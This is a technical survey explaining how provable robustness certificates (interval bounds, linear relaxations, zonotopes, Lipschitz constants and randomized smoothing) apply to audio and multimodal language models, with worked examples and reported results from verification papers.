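# Provable Robustness Certificates for Audio and Multimodal Language Models

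## What a robustness certificate says about a model that hears, sees and writes

A robustness certificate is a proof that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter a model's output. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. As the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) points out, most defences aim to stop known attacks, and attackers who adapt can often break them. A certificate covers every change smaller than the stated amount, including changes that nobody has tried yet.

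Much of the theory of robustness certificates was developed for image classifiers, which take a fixed grid of pixels and return one label from a short list. An audio language model takes a recording and writes text about it or in reply to it. A multimodal language model takes some mixture of sound, images, video and text. Researchers must define the input, the size of a change and the output before a proof about these systems is meaningful, and they define them in different ways. Most published certificates cover only one part of such a system.

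### One spoken request, from waveform to text

Suppose someone asks a phone, "Which bird is singing behind me?" in a three-second recording. Audio Flamingo Next, an open model from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, is a convenient example because its paper, *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026), gives the dimensions of nearly every stage.

The three-second recording arrives as a waveform of 48,000 numbers, 16,000 per second. A front end, which is fixed signal processing with no learned parameters, cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures each window's energy in 128 frequency bands on a logarithmic scale. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitch roughly as human hearing does, so the result is called a log-mel spectrogram. It has about 300 columns of 128 numbers. An encoder, a neural network based on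 OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, turns the spectrogram into 50 vectors per second, each 1,280 numbers long. Pooling merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, which leaves one per 40 milliseconds, or about 75 in total. A two-layer network (the projector, or adaptor) maps these vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model, which has seven billion parameters, takes them in alongside any written instruction and generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next.

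*Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) and *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both describe this division into encoder, projector and language model as the usual one. Images go through a separate encoder. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the vectors from the vision and audio encoders join the text in a single sequence (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*). *OmniSIFT* (2026) uses the same layout for video, with picture and sound vectors grouped into two-second blocks. The language model's layers mix everything in the sequence, so a change to the picture can alter how the model interprets the sound.

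Some designs depart from this plan in ways that matter for a proof. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) removes the encoder and passes the spectrogram through optional light convolution layers and one linear layer, then straight into the language model. That leaves less network to analyse before the language model, but the language model must also do the encoder's work. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) represents each frame of audio as 16 discrete codes, and the model looks up a vector for each code and adds the vectors together. A small change to the waveform has no effect downstream unless it changes at least one code, and then the model's input jumps. Continuous vectors can shift slightly with every small change in the sound. Luo and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which continuous features give an attacker more room, while compression into codes may discard acoustic cues that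 matter for safety.

An attacker, or a proof, can work at several points on this path.

| Point | Who can change it | What a certificate placed there covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | anyone who can play a sound near the microphone or edit the file | changes added to the recording |
| Log-mel spectrogram | someone with access to the software behind the front end | changes to the features |
| Image pixels | anyone who supplies or edits the picture | changes to the picture, with the other inputs held fixed unless the proof includes them |
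| Encoder or projector vectors | in practice, only someone inside the system | the later stages alone, for a given movement of the vectors |
| Prompt text | the user, or whoever wrote a document that the model takes in | replaced, added or deleted tokens |

A guarantee in one row does not automatically carry over to another. The log-mel transform is nonlinear and has no inverse, so a ball of spectrograms does not correspond to any comparable ball of waveforms, as *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Two proofs can still be combined if the second covers every change that the first allows. Suppose one proof shows that a waveform change of size at most $r$ moves the encoder's output by at most $\eta$, and another shows that the reply stays the same for every movement up to $\eta$. Together they show that the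 reply stays the same for every waveform change up to $r$. The first proof alone does not establish whether the reply will change.

Researchers must also choose what counts as a change in the output. For a classifier, it is a change of label. For written text, counting every difference would be too strict, since one different comma would be a failure. Researchers therefore prove a coarser property, such as that the next token stays the same, or that a judge (a second model that sorts text into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless) still assigns the same class.

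### The size of a change

Write the original input as a list of $d$ numbers $x$ and the altered input as $x + \delta$. Certificates measure $\delta$ in three main ways:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0.$$

The ℓ2 size is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ size is the largest single entry, and the ℓ0 size counts the entries that changed. For sound there is also the signal-to-noise ratio, which relates the change to the loudness of the recording:

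$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2} \text{ decibels.}$$

A higher SNR means a smaller change, which takes some getting used to.

One second of speech, recorded as 16,000 samples and scaled to a root-mean-square level of 1, is a vector of Euclidean length $\sqrt{16000} \approx 126.5$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel between 0 and 1, contains 150,528 numbers.

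| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: every sample moves by 0.001 (a faint hiss) | 16,000 | 0.001 | 0.126 | 60 dB |
| Sound: one sample moves by 0.126 (a click) | 1 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 60 dB |
| Image: every value moves by one grey level, 1/255 | 150,528 | 0.0039 | 1.52 | – |
| Image: one black pixel turns white | 3 | 1 | 1.73 | – |

The hiss and the click have the same ℓ2 size and the same SNR, but they sound clearly different. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.002 covers the hiss but not the click, and an ℓ0 certificate for three entries covers the white pixel but not the grey-level shift. The choice of norm is therefore part of the threat model, the set of changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make.

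Park and colleagues certified a keyword spotter on one-second clips. At their lowest noise setting, the median certified ℓ2 radius was 0.007996. For a signal with an ℓ2 norm of 126.5, that is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 84 dB, or a change about 1/15,800 of the signal's amplitude. This ratio depends on the recording's amplitude as well as the radius. If the amplitude doubles and the radius stays the same, the SNR rises by 6 dB and the guarantee covers a change half as large relative to the sound.

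Converting a certificate from one norm to another is possible but weakens the guarantee in high dimensions. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) work out the general rule in *Position*, a critique of the field. In the most common case, an ℓ2 radius of $r$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $r/\sqrt{d}$. For the image above, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, which is less than one grey level. A model with several inputs also needs a perturbation budget for each. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the attacker a separate limit $\epsilon_i$ for each modality.

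### Certified radius, true radius, smallest attack

Let $F(x)$ be whatever property of the output the proof concerns, such as a label or a judge's class. The true radius at $x$ is the distance to the nearest input where that property differs:

$$r^*(x) = \inf \{\, \|x - x'\| : F(x') \neq F(x) \,\}.$$

The certified radius $r_{\text{cert}}(x)$ is the largest distance for which someone has proved that $F(x') = F(x)$ at every closer $x'$. An attack is a search for an $x'$ that breaks the property, usually by following the model's gradients. If the closest one it finds lies at distance $r_{\text{att}}(x)$, then

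$$r_{\text{cert}}(x) \;\le\; r^*(x) \;\le\; r_{\text{att}}(x).$$

The left inequality holds because a valid proof cannot certify a distance beyond that of a counterexample, and the right one holds because the attack has found a counterexample. A failed attack adds no bound to this chain, since a better search may still succeed at the same distance.

Li and colleagues express the same relation as an optimisation problem. The aim is to find the smallest margin between the right label's score and a rival's score within the ball of permitted changes. Any altered input in the ball gives an upper bound on that minimum, while a proof gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is positive for every rival, no permitted change can alter the label.

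A small certified radius is ambiguous on its own. Suppose two models each have a certified radius of 0.1. An attack breaks the first at 0.12, so that model is fragile and the proof is about as good as any proof could be. The best attack on the second succeeds only at 3, so its true radius lies somewhere between 0.1 and 3. The proof may be missing nearly all of the model's robustness, or the attack may be a poor one. A better proof or a stronger attack would narrow the range.

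For standard networks, the exact decision problem for $r^*$ is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in network size. Li and colleagues also cite a stronger result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius an exact method would prove. Some looseness is therefore inherent in the problem, although these are worst-case results and researchers can train networks to be easier to verify.

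### Sound, loose and vacuous

A certification method is sound if the radius it certifies, $r_{\text{cert}}$, never exceeds the true radius, $r^*$. It is loose if $r_{\text{cert}}$ is far below $r^*$. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that returns zero for every input is sound.

A certificate can also be vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, either because its radius is negligible or because a useless model could satisfy the same statement. For example, a keyword spotter that answers "stop" to every recording has an infinite true radius, which is trivial to prove because no change to the recording can alter the answer. Cullen and colleagues use such a classifier to illustrate that certifying every input gives no information about accuracy. Similarly, an assistant that replies "I can't help with that" to everything would have an unlimited certified radius, because a judge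 would class every reply as harmless.

The usual protection against this is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. On a balanced test with 12 classes, the "stop" classifier would score about 8% at every radius. The keyword spotter of Park and colleagues, also with 12 classes, scored about 92%, counting any certified radius above zero. For an assistant, the analogous check must include whether it answers harmless requests at all.

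Even a large radius from a good model does not show that a particular answer is right. The nearest input with a different output may be an attack on a correct answer, but the model may also have been wrong already, and Cullen and colleagues note that adversarial examples can carry certificates of their own. In deployment, nobody has the true label to check against. The certificate is still useful to a defender. If the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius at the received input, the original recording lies inside the same ball, so the model would have given it the same answer, whether right or wrong.

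### Proofs with and without chance

Some certificates are deterministic, meaning that the method always declines to certify if a harmful change exists within the stated radius. Others, chiefly those from randomized smoothing, hold with a stated probability. Randomized smoothing replaces a model's answer with its majority answer over noisy copies of the input, and it has to estimate that majority from a finite sample. Li and colleagues define such a method as one that declines with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ whenever a harmful change exists. Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001 and drew 10,000 noisy copies of each clip to compute its certificate. Over their 5,074 keyword clips, that allows at most about five false certificates on average.

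The probability that a certificate is wrong comes from the defender's own sampling. It doesn't measure how often the model answers correctly. A correct certificate covers every change inside the ball, so an attacker gains nothing by trying a million of them.

### What recent surveys count as certified

The certificates that Jain and colleagues report for multimodal language models cover individual components, with smoothing-based guarantees for vision-language encoders and a prompt-level scheme for medical vision-language models. They describe end-to-end certification of fusion (the mixing of modalities), token-by-token generation and instruction following as still challenging. This leaves jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developers forbade, largely outside current guarantees. Of the 65 works they tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, though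 they excluded preprints that had not passed peer review, so some of the newest work is missing. Luo and colleagues call the defences of audio language models "limited and immature", and they list randomized smoothing adapted to audio among the directions for future work. Certificates do exist for other audio systems, since Park and colleagues cite earlier ones for both speech recognition and speaker recognition. But there is still no proof that runs from the waveform through the language model to the written answer.

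## Bounding every layer: intervals, linear relaxations and Lipschitz constants

The most direct way to build a certificate is to follow the whole set of permitted inputs through the network. A verifier (the program that attempts the proof) starts with the ball of changes around one input and computes a set that contains everything the first layer could output. It then passes that set to the second layer and repeats the process through the last layer. If every point in the final set has the same label, no change in the ball can alter the label. This procedure, called bound propagation, is sound because each set contains every possible output of its layer. It is usually loose because the sets also contain points that the layers could never output. The proof is deterministic, but the verifier must allow for rounding errors in its own arithmetic.

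### Intervals

The simplest kind of set is a box, with one lower and one upper limit for each number in a layer. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) gives the rule for a linear layer $Ax + b$, which turns a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$ into a box with centre $Ac + b$ and half-widths $|A|r$. Here $|A|$ is the matrix $A$ with its minus signs removed. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), the verifier applies the function to both limits. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

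Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because it does not track how values depend on each other. Suppose $x$ lies in $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and the network computes $x - x$. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts $[-0.1, 0.1]$ from $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and gets $[-0.2, 0.2]$, because it allows the first $x$ to be 0.1 while the second is $-0.1$. Trained networks contain many such cancellations, since thousands of neurons depend on the same few pixels or samples, and each cancellation that interval arithmetic fails to capture widens the bounds for the next layer.

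### Lines and zonotopes

Linear relaxation avoids much of this by keeping the input in the formula. For every neuron, the verifier stores a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of earlier neurons, so the bounds for $x - x$ cancel to 0. The best-known versions are CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), and most of the verifiers below extend one of them.

ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. If the neuron's input $s$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

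$$\alpha s \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(s) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is a free choice, and later methods gain much of their precision by choosing it well.

A tiny network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, two neurons $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and output $a + b$, whose true maximum is 2. Both neurons receive inputs between −2 and 2, so the linear relaxation's upper bounds are $a \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1$ and $b \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$. Adding them cancels $x_2$ and gives $a + b \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately by 2, so it misses this cancellation and gives $a + b \le 4$.

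In a deeper network the verifier works backwards. It writes the quantity of interest in terms of the last layer, replaces each neuron with its upper line where the coefficient is positive and its lower line where the coefficient is negative, and repeats until only the input remains. If the resulting upper bound is $\Lambda \cdot x + \Delta$, its largest value over the ball $\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon$ is

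$$\Lambda \cdot x_0 + \Delta + \epsilon \,\|\Lambda\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

The verifier computes an upper bound on each rival's score minus the winner's score. If every bound is negative, the label is certified at radius $\epsilon$. A binary search over $\epsilon$ then finds the largest radius that the method can prove.

A zonotope is another way to keep track of shared origins. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding any multiple between −1 and 1 of each vector in a list. These vectors are called generators. The number $x$ from before would be $0.1\,e_1$, with $e_1$ between −1 and 1, and $x - x$ is again exactly 0. Linear layers map a zonotope to another zonotope with no loss of precision. At a ReLU, the verifier rescales the set and adds a new generator to cover the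 error. Girard introduced zonotopes in 2005 for checking systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, and Gehr and colleagues first used them on neural networks in 2018, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). The list of generators grows with every layer, so in practice verifiers drop some and accept a larger set to run faster.

| Method | Bounds on $a + b$ |
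|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 |
| Linear relaxation with $\alpha = 0$ | 0 to 3 |
| Truth | 0 to 2 |

### Through the audio front end

A recording passes through a front end before it enters the network, unlike an image, which enters as raw pixels. A certificate about waveforms therefore has to cover the front end. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) shows how to do this with linear bounds.

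They rearranged the front end into four operations. The first combines pre-emphasis (subtracting 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample), windowing and the Fourier transform into a single matrix. All three are linear, so the bounds pass through exactly. The second operation squares the Fourier coefficients to get energies, which is nonlinear. The third applies the mel filters, which are linear because they only add up energies with fixed weights. The fourth takes the logarithm, which is nonlinear.

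For a coefficient $y$ between $l$ and $u$, the natural linear bounds on $y^2$ are the line joining the ends of the curve, which bounds it from above, and the tangent at the midpoint, which bounds it from below. With $y$ between 1 and 4, the tangent is $5y - 6.25$. At $y = 1$ it gives an energy of −1.25, whose logarithm is undefined, while the true energy is 1. Such a bound would be harmless in image verification. Ryou and colleagues move the point of tangency so that the lower line stays non-negative, with a safety threshold of $10^{-5}$.

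The logarithm also causes trouble near silence because its slope at energy $E$ is $1/E$, which reaches a million at $E = 10^{-6}$. Without a floor, an arbitrarily small change to a silent band could move the spectrogram by any amount. Whisper's published code replaces any mel energy below $10^{-10}$ with that value before taking the base-10 logarithm. The slope can therefore reach $1/(10^{-10} \ln 10)$, or about 4.3 billion per unit of energy. With respect to the Fourier coefficient, whose square is the energy, the slope at the floor is only about 87,000. The code then raises every log value more than 8 below the recording's maximum to that level, and this second floor is usually the higher one. If the loudest band has energy 1, the effective floor is $10^{-8}$. The second floor also makes every quiet cell of the spectrogram depend on the loudest one, so a proof has to bound that maximum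 as well.

After the front end, Ryou and colleagues placed LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a recording frame by frame and carry a state from each frame to the next. An LSTM multiplies pairs of curved functions, such as a sigmoid (an S-shaped function between 0 and 1) of one quantity and a hyperbolic tangent of another. Each product forms a surface, and no formula gives the best plane below it. Their verifier, PROVER, samples 100 points on the surface and fits a plane to them by linear programming. It then solves for every place where the plane could cut through the surface and shifts the plane by the worst violation, which makes the bound sound even between the sampled points. PROVER builds five such planes per product and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best proves the label being checked.

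They tested two speech classifiers, one that recognizes spoken digits and one that distinguishes 35 words. For the digit model, they used the first 100 recordings it classified correctly. The attacker may change every sample by a set fraction of the recording's peak. They express the ratio of change to peak in decibels, so −90 dB is a smaller change than −70 dB.

| Speech classifier | Accuracy | Change allowed | Certified |
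|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits, two LSTM layers of 32 units, fixed planes | 83.6% | −90 dB | 86% |
| the same | | −80 dB | 70% |
| 35 words, two LSTM layers of 50 units, optimised planes | 80% | −110 dB | 75% |
| the same | | −100 dB | 46% |

Much of the precision comes from the front end. Switching to plain intervals for the squaring and the logarithm alone cut the share of digits certified from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. Optimising the mixture of planes helped most for large changes, and at −70 dB it certified twice as many digits as the fixed planes.

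The radii are tiny. A change of −90 dB is about 1/32,000 of the peak, roughly one step of 16-bit audio in a recording that uses the full range. The 35-word model's 46% is for changes of a third of a step. Longer inputs are also harder to certify. In a companion experiment with small images cut into strips, one-layer LSTMs were certified on 91% of images with 4 strips and 63% with 7, at the same $\epsilon$. The spoken-digit recordings averaged about 15 frames, while the three-second bird recording has about 300.

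### Through attention

Whisper-style encoders and language models are transformers, which are built around attention. In an attention head, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. Attention is awkward to verify because it multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and all four depend on the input.

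An attention head with two tokens and one-number vectors shows the effect. The attacker controls $x$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Token 1 has query $1 + x$ and key $1 - x$, so its score is $(1+x)(1-x) = 1 - x^2$, which lies between 0.99 and 1. Token 2 has key 0, so its score is 0. The values are fixed at 1 and 0, so the output is the weight on token 1, $e^{s}/(e^{s} + 1)$, where $s$ is token 1's score.

Interval arithmetic multiplies $[0.9, 1.1]$ by $[0.9, 1.1]$ and bounds the score between 0.81 and 1.21. If the verifier then computes the weight by dividing intervals as if the numerator and denominator were independent, it gets a range of 0.52 to 1.03, even though a weight cannot exceed 1. It can narrow this range to 0.692 to 0.770 by using the fact that the weight increases with the score. The true range is 0.729 to 0.731.

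Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, bounded the product with planes instead. For a query $q$ between $q^L$ and $q^U$ and a key $k$ between $k^L$ and $k^U$,

$$k^L q + q^L k - q^L k^L \;\le\; qk \;\le\; k^U q + q^L k - q^L k^U.$$

In the example, the lower plane gives exactly 0.99 and the upper plane gives $1.01 + 0.2x$, which is at most 1.03. A mirror-image upper plane gives $1.01 - 0.2x$. Averaging the two upper planes cancels the $x$ and gives 1.01. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, built their verifier, BuFFeT, on this mixing. They showed that choosing the mixture is mathematically the same as choosing the slope $\alpha$ for a ReLU, which let them reuse existing optimisation methods for ReLU networks.

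| Method | Score of token 1 | Output | Width compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.692 to 0.770 | 40 times |
| One pair of planes | 0.99 to 1.03 | 0.729 to 0.737 | 4 times |
| Averaged planes | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.729 to 0.733 | twice |
| Truth | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.729 to 0.731 | – |

If the attacker's range shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the error of linear relaxations falls about a hundredfold, but the error of intervals falls only about tenfold. Ataei (2026) judges certificates by this scaling in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. Interval bounds for attention are first-order, which means that they overestimate the output's movement by a fixed fraction however small the change is. Ataei also proves that the exact worst case can be found in polynomial time when the query is fixed, but that finding it is NP-hard, with as few as two tokens, when the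 query and the tokens can all vary within boxes. The difficulty of the exact problem therefore doesn't come from the softmax, which many researchers regard as the obstacle.

### How large a transformer verifiers can handle

Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four heads and 256-dimensional vectors, and let the attacker move the vector of a single word. For 10 test sentences from Yelp reviews, they averaged the ℓ2 radius over the possible positions of that word. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label, to get an upper bound on the true radius.

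| Layers | Radius by intervals | Radius by linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance to the nearest harmful word barely changes with depth, but the certified radius shrinks sharply. With intervals, it falls by a factor of about 1,400 when the second layer is added and by a further factor of 300 with the third. With linear relaxation, it falls from 48% of the upper limit to 7%. Some of that decline might be real, since a perturbation that doesn't correspond to any word could change the label at a much smaller distance, but nothing suggests that the models became hundreds of thousands of times more fragile. The team had already made verification easier by removing the division by the variance from the normalisation layers, which left accuracy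 about the same. They left out BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, because no method at the time could verify it tightly.

Attention also makes the bounds slower to compute, because every output position depends on every input position. Computing them entirely backwards took about 140 seconds per Yelp sentence on a smaller model. Shi and colleagues carried the bounds forwards through attention and backwards through everything else, which took about 26 seconds and gave almost the same radii.

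*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) made the next large gain by adapting zonotopes to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. It reported average radii 28 times larger than the previous best for its verifier, DeepT, and was the first to certify transformers on long sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with a synonym. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tightened the bounds on softmax, improving on existing linear bounds for small attention networks on handwritten digits and for a sentiment transformer.

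By 2026, Liu and colleagues had certified models with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, as well as TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. When one word's vector could move, measured in ℓ1, their optimised planes gave certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method on the six-layer model, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. The gain on a one-layer model was small. Searching for a radius on the six-layer model took 974 seconds on average, compared with 11 for the older method. The six layers contain roughly nine million weights, so the language model in the bird example is more than 700 times as large.

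These tests measure distance between word vectors, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around one word may contain few other real words. This is less of a problem for sound and images. The vectors that an audio projector passes to a language model can take intermediate values, so a ball around one describes changes that could occur.

Zonotopes also certify fewer queries as depth increases. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passed them layer by layer through a toy transformer with four layers. At a perturbation size of 0.005, the share of certified queries fell to 12.5% at layer 2 and 0% at layer 3, counting from layer 0. The paper's alternative replaces the earlier layers with a single linear approximation at the original input and recovers the lost cases, but it estimates the approximation error from 30 perturbed points. PROVER's sampling did not make its bounds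 unsound because an exact correction followed it. Here, the error could be larger between the sampled points, so without a further bound the result is an estimate of robustness rather than a proof.

Ataei tested a larger trained model, one head at a time. The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads. His certificate bounds the score and the value jointly through conic programming, a form of convex optimisation. It was tighter than CROWN and its optimised version on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results measure how much precision standard linear bounds lose in a single head of a real language model, but they don't certify GPT-2's output.

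Generated text is also harder to certify than the output of these classifiers because the verifier must rule out more rival scores. A sentiment classifier with two labels has one rival score, and the 35-word speech model had 34. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 99,999 for each token it generates.

### Lipschitz certificates

Another deterministic approach summarises the network in a single number. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the winning score minus the best rival score, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for that margin. A change of size $r$ lowers the margin by at most $Lr$, so the label cannot change while

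$$r < \frac{m(x)}{L}.$$

Once $L$ is known, each certificate requires only one run of the model. Cullen and colleagues note that such certificates can be ten times faster to compute than those from randomized smoothing, but that the radii are often smaller and fewer architectures are suitable. An encoder's Lipschitz constant also provides the bound required for the two-stage proof in the previous section, since a waveform change of size $r$ moves the encoder's output by at most $\eta = Lr$.

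The usual way to get a Lipschitz constant for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. Suppose a network has 32 transformer blocks, each with constant 2. This is a modest value, because a block adds a correction to its input, so its constant can reach 2 even if the correction's constant is only 1. The product is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. With an output margin of 10, the certified radius is then $10/2^{32}$, or about 2.3 billionths. For the one-second recording from the first section, which has Euclidean length 126.5, a perturbation of that size would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 215 dB.

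The product can be far too large, because it allows for every block stretching the same change as far as possible. Suppose that odd-numbered blocks double one coordinate and halve another, and that even-numbered blocks do the reverse. Each block has constant 2, so the product over 32 blocks is about 4.3 billion. But the blocks together return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the certified radius is smaller than it could be by that same factor of 4.3 billion.

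Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant to multiply with those of other layers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim et al., 2021) proved this and traced the problem to tokens whose vector is zero. Such a token's scores are all zero wherever the other tokens are, so its weights are uniform and it averages tokens that may be very far apart. For example, take three one-number tokens at 0, $t$ and $-t$, with all the head's weight matrices set to 1. The output for the token at 0 is 0. If that token moves slightly, its weights shift towards one of the distant tokens, and the output changes at a rate of $(1 + 2t^2)/3$. This rate is 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$, and it grows without limit, so no finite constant covers every $t$.

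Lipschitz constants exist within a bounded region, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects several. They grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the vectors, which is a problem for audio because even a short recording fills dozens of positions. Most transformers normalise each token just before attention, which limits the size of the vectors. But normalisation divides by the token's standard deviation, so it is steep for tokens whose entries are nearly equal. The small constant added to avoid dividing by zero sets the worst-case slope, as it does for the logarithm near silence. With the commonly used value of $10^{-5}$, the slope can reach about 316 times the learned scale.

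Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the three-token example, the tokens at 10 and −10 then get weights of about $e^{-100}$, and the rate of change is about 1. The new attention has a global Lipschitz constant only if the queries and keys share the same weight matrix. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) describes another change, which scales queries and keys to a fixed length so that the score depends only on the angle between them. Both changes produce a different model, so neither gives a certificate for a transformer already trained with ordinary attention.

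### What better relaxations cannot fix

Choosing better lines can't remove all of the looseness. In the network with output $a + b$, linear relaxation gave an upper bound of 3, but the true maximum is 2. The two lines around a ReLU already include the tightest possible upper bound for that neuron alone. The point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $a = b = 1.5$ satisfies every valid convex constraint on $a$ alone or $b$ alone, so no method that relaxes each neuron separately and convexly can prove a bound below 3. A proof of 2 has to use the fact that $a$ and $b$ can't both be large.

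Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex barrier in 2019, and Ataei finds a counterpart for attention. A verifier that treats operations one at a time adds up the worst-case second-order error of each, even when no single input causes them all. On GPT-2's blocks, CROWN's measured looseness closely followed the predicted size of the resulting overestimate.

Two ways past the barrier are to relax several neurons jointly and to split the problem into cases. Fixing the signs of both neurons' inputs in the small network gives four cases. The network is linear in each, and its maximum over all four is exactly 2. But $n$ neurons may require $2^n$ cases, which is how the NP-hardness of exact verification shows up in practice.

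### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also tighten the bounds by changing the network instead of the proof method. Certified training runs bound propagation during training and adds the worst-case scores to the loss, which steers the weights towards values that give tight bounds. Two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. For $x$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, a network that computes $10x - 9x$ has interval bounds of −1.9 to 1.9, while one that returns $x$ directly has bounds of −0.1 to 0.1. Training on the bounds pushes weights from the first form towards the second, so even intervals, which take little compute, can then prove something useful.

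The extra loss lowers accuracy, because networks sometimes make fine distinctions using large terms that nearly cancel, and the loss penalises these terms whether or not they are useful. Cullen and colleagues also point out that bound-based methods need changes to the training procedure, restrict the choice of architecture, and take too much time and memory for complex models or high-dimensional data. A developer who wanted such a certificate for an existing audio encoder would have to retrain it, computing the bounds during training. Randomized smoothing is the method that scales to models of this size, because it only needs to run the model and observe its outputs.

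## How a vote over noisy copies becomes a proved radius

Randomized smoothing works with any model that returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as a keyword spotter, or an assistant combined with a judge that classifies its replies. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a class with a large majority still wins. Lecuyer and co-authors first derived a certified radius from this idea, using tools from differential privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone.

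Write $f$ for the base model. The noise $\varepsilon$ has one independent, normally distributed entry for each of the $d$ numbers in the input, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed model $g$ returns the most probable answer under that noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr[f(x + \varepsilon) = c].$$

Let $A$ be the class that wins at $x$, and let $p$ be the probability that $f$ outputs $A$ on a noisy copy of $x$. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, but the proof is easier to follow if we first treat $p$ as known and introduce sampling afterwards.

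### The worst model that fits the votes

An attacker replaces $x$ with $x + \delta$. The defender wants to show that $A$ still wins, but knows only $f$'s vote share for $A$ at $x$. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider every base model that gives $A$ a share of at least $p$ at $x$, and find the one that gives $A$ the smallest share at $x + \delta$. If that smallest share is more than half, $A$ wins at $x + \delta$ for every such model, including $f$.

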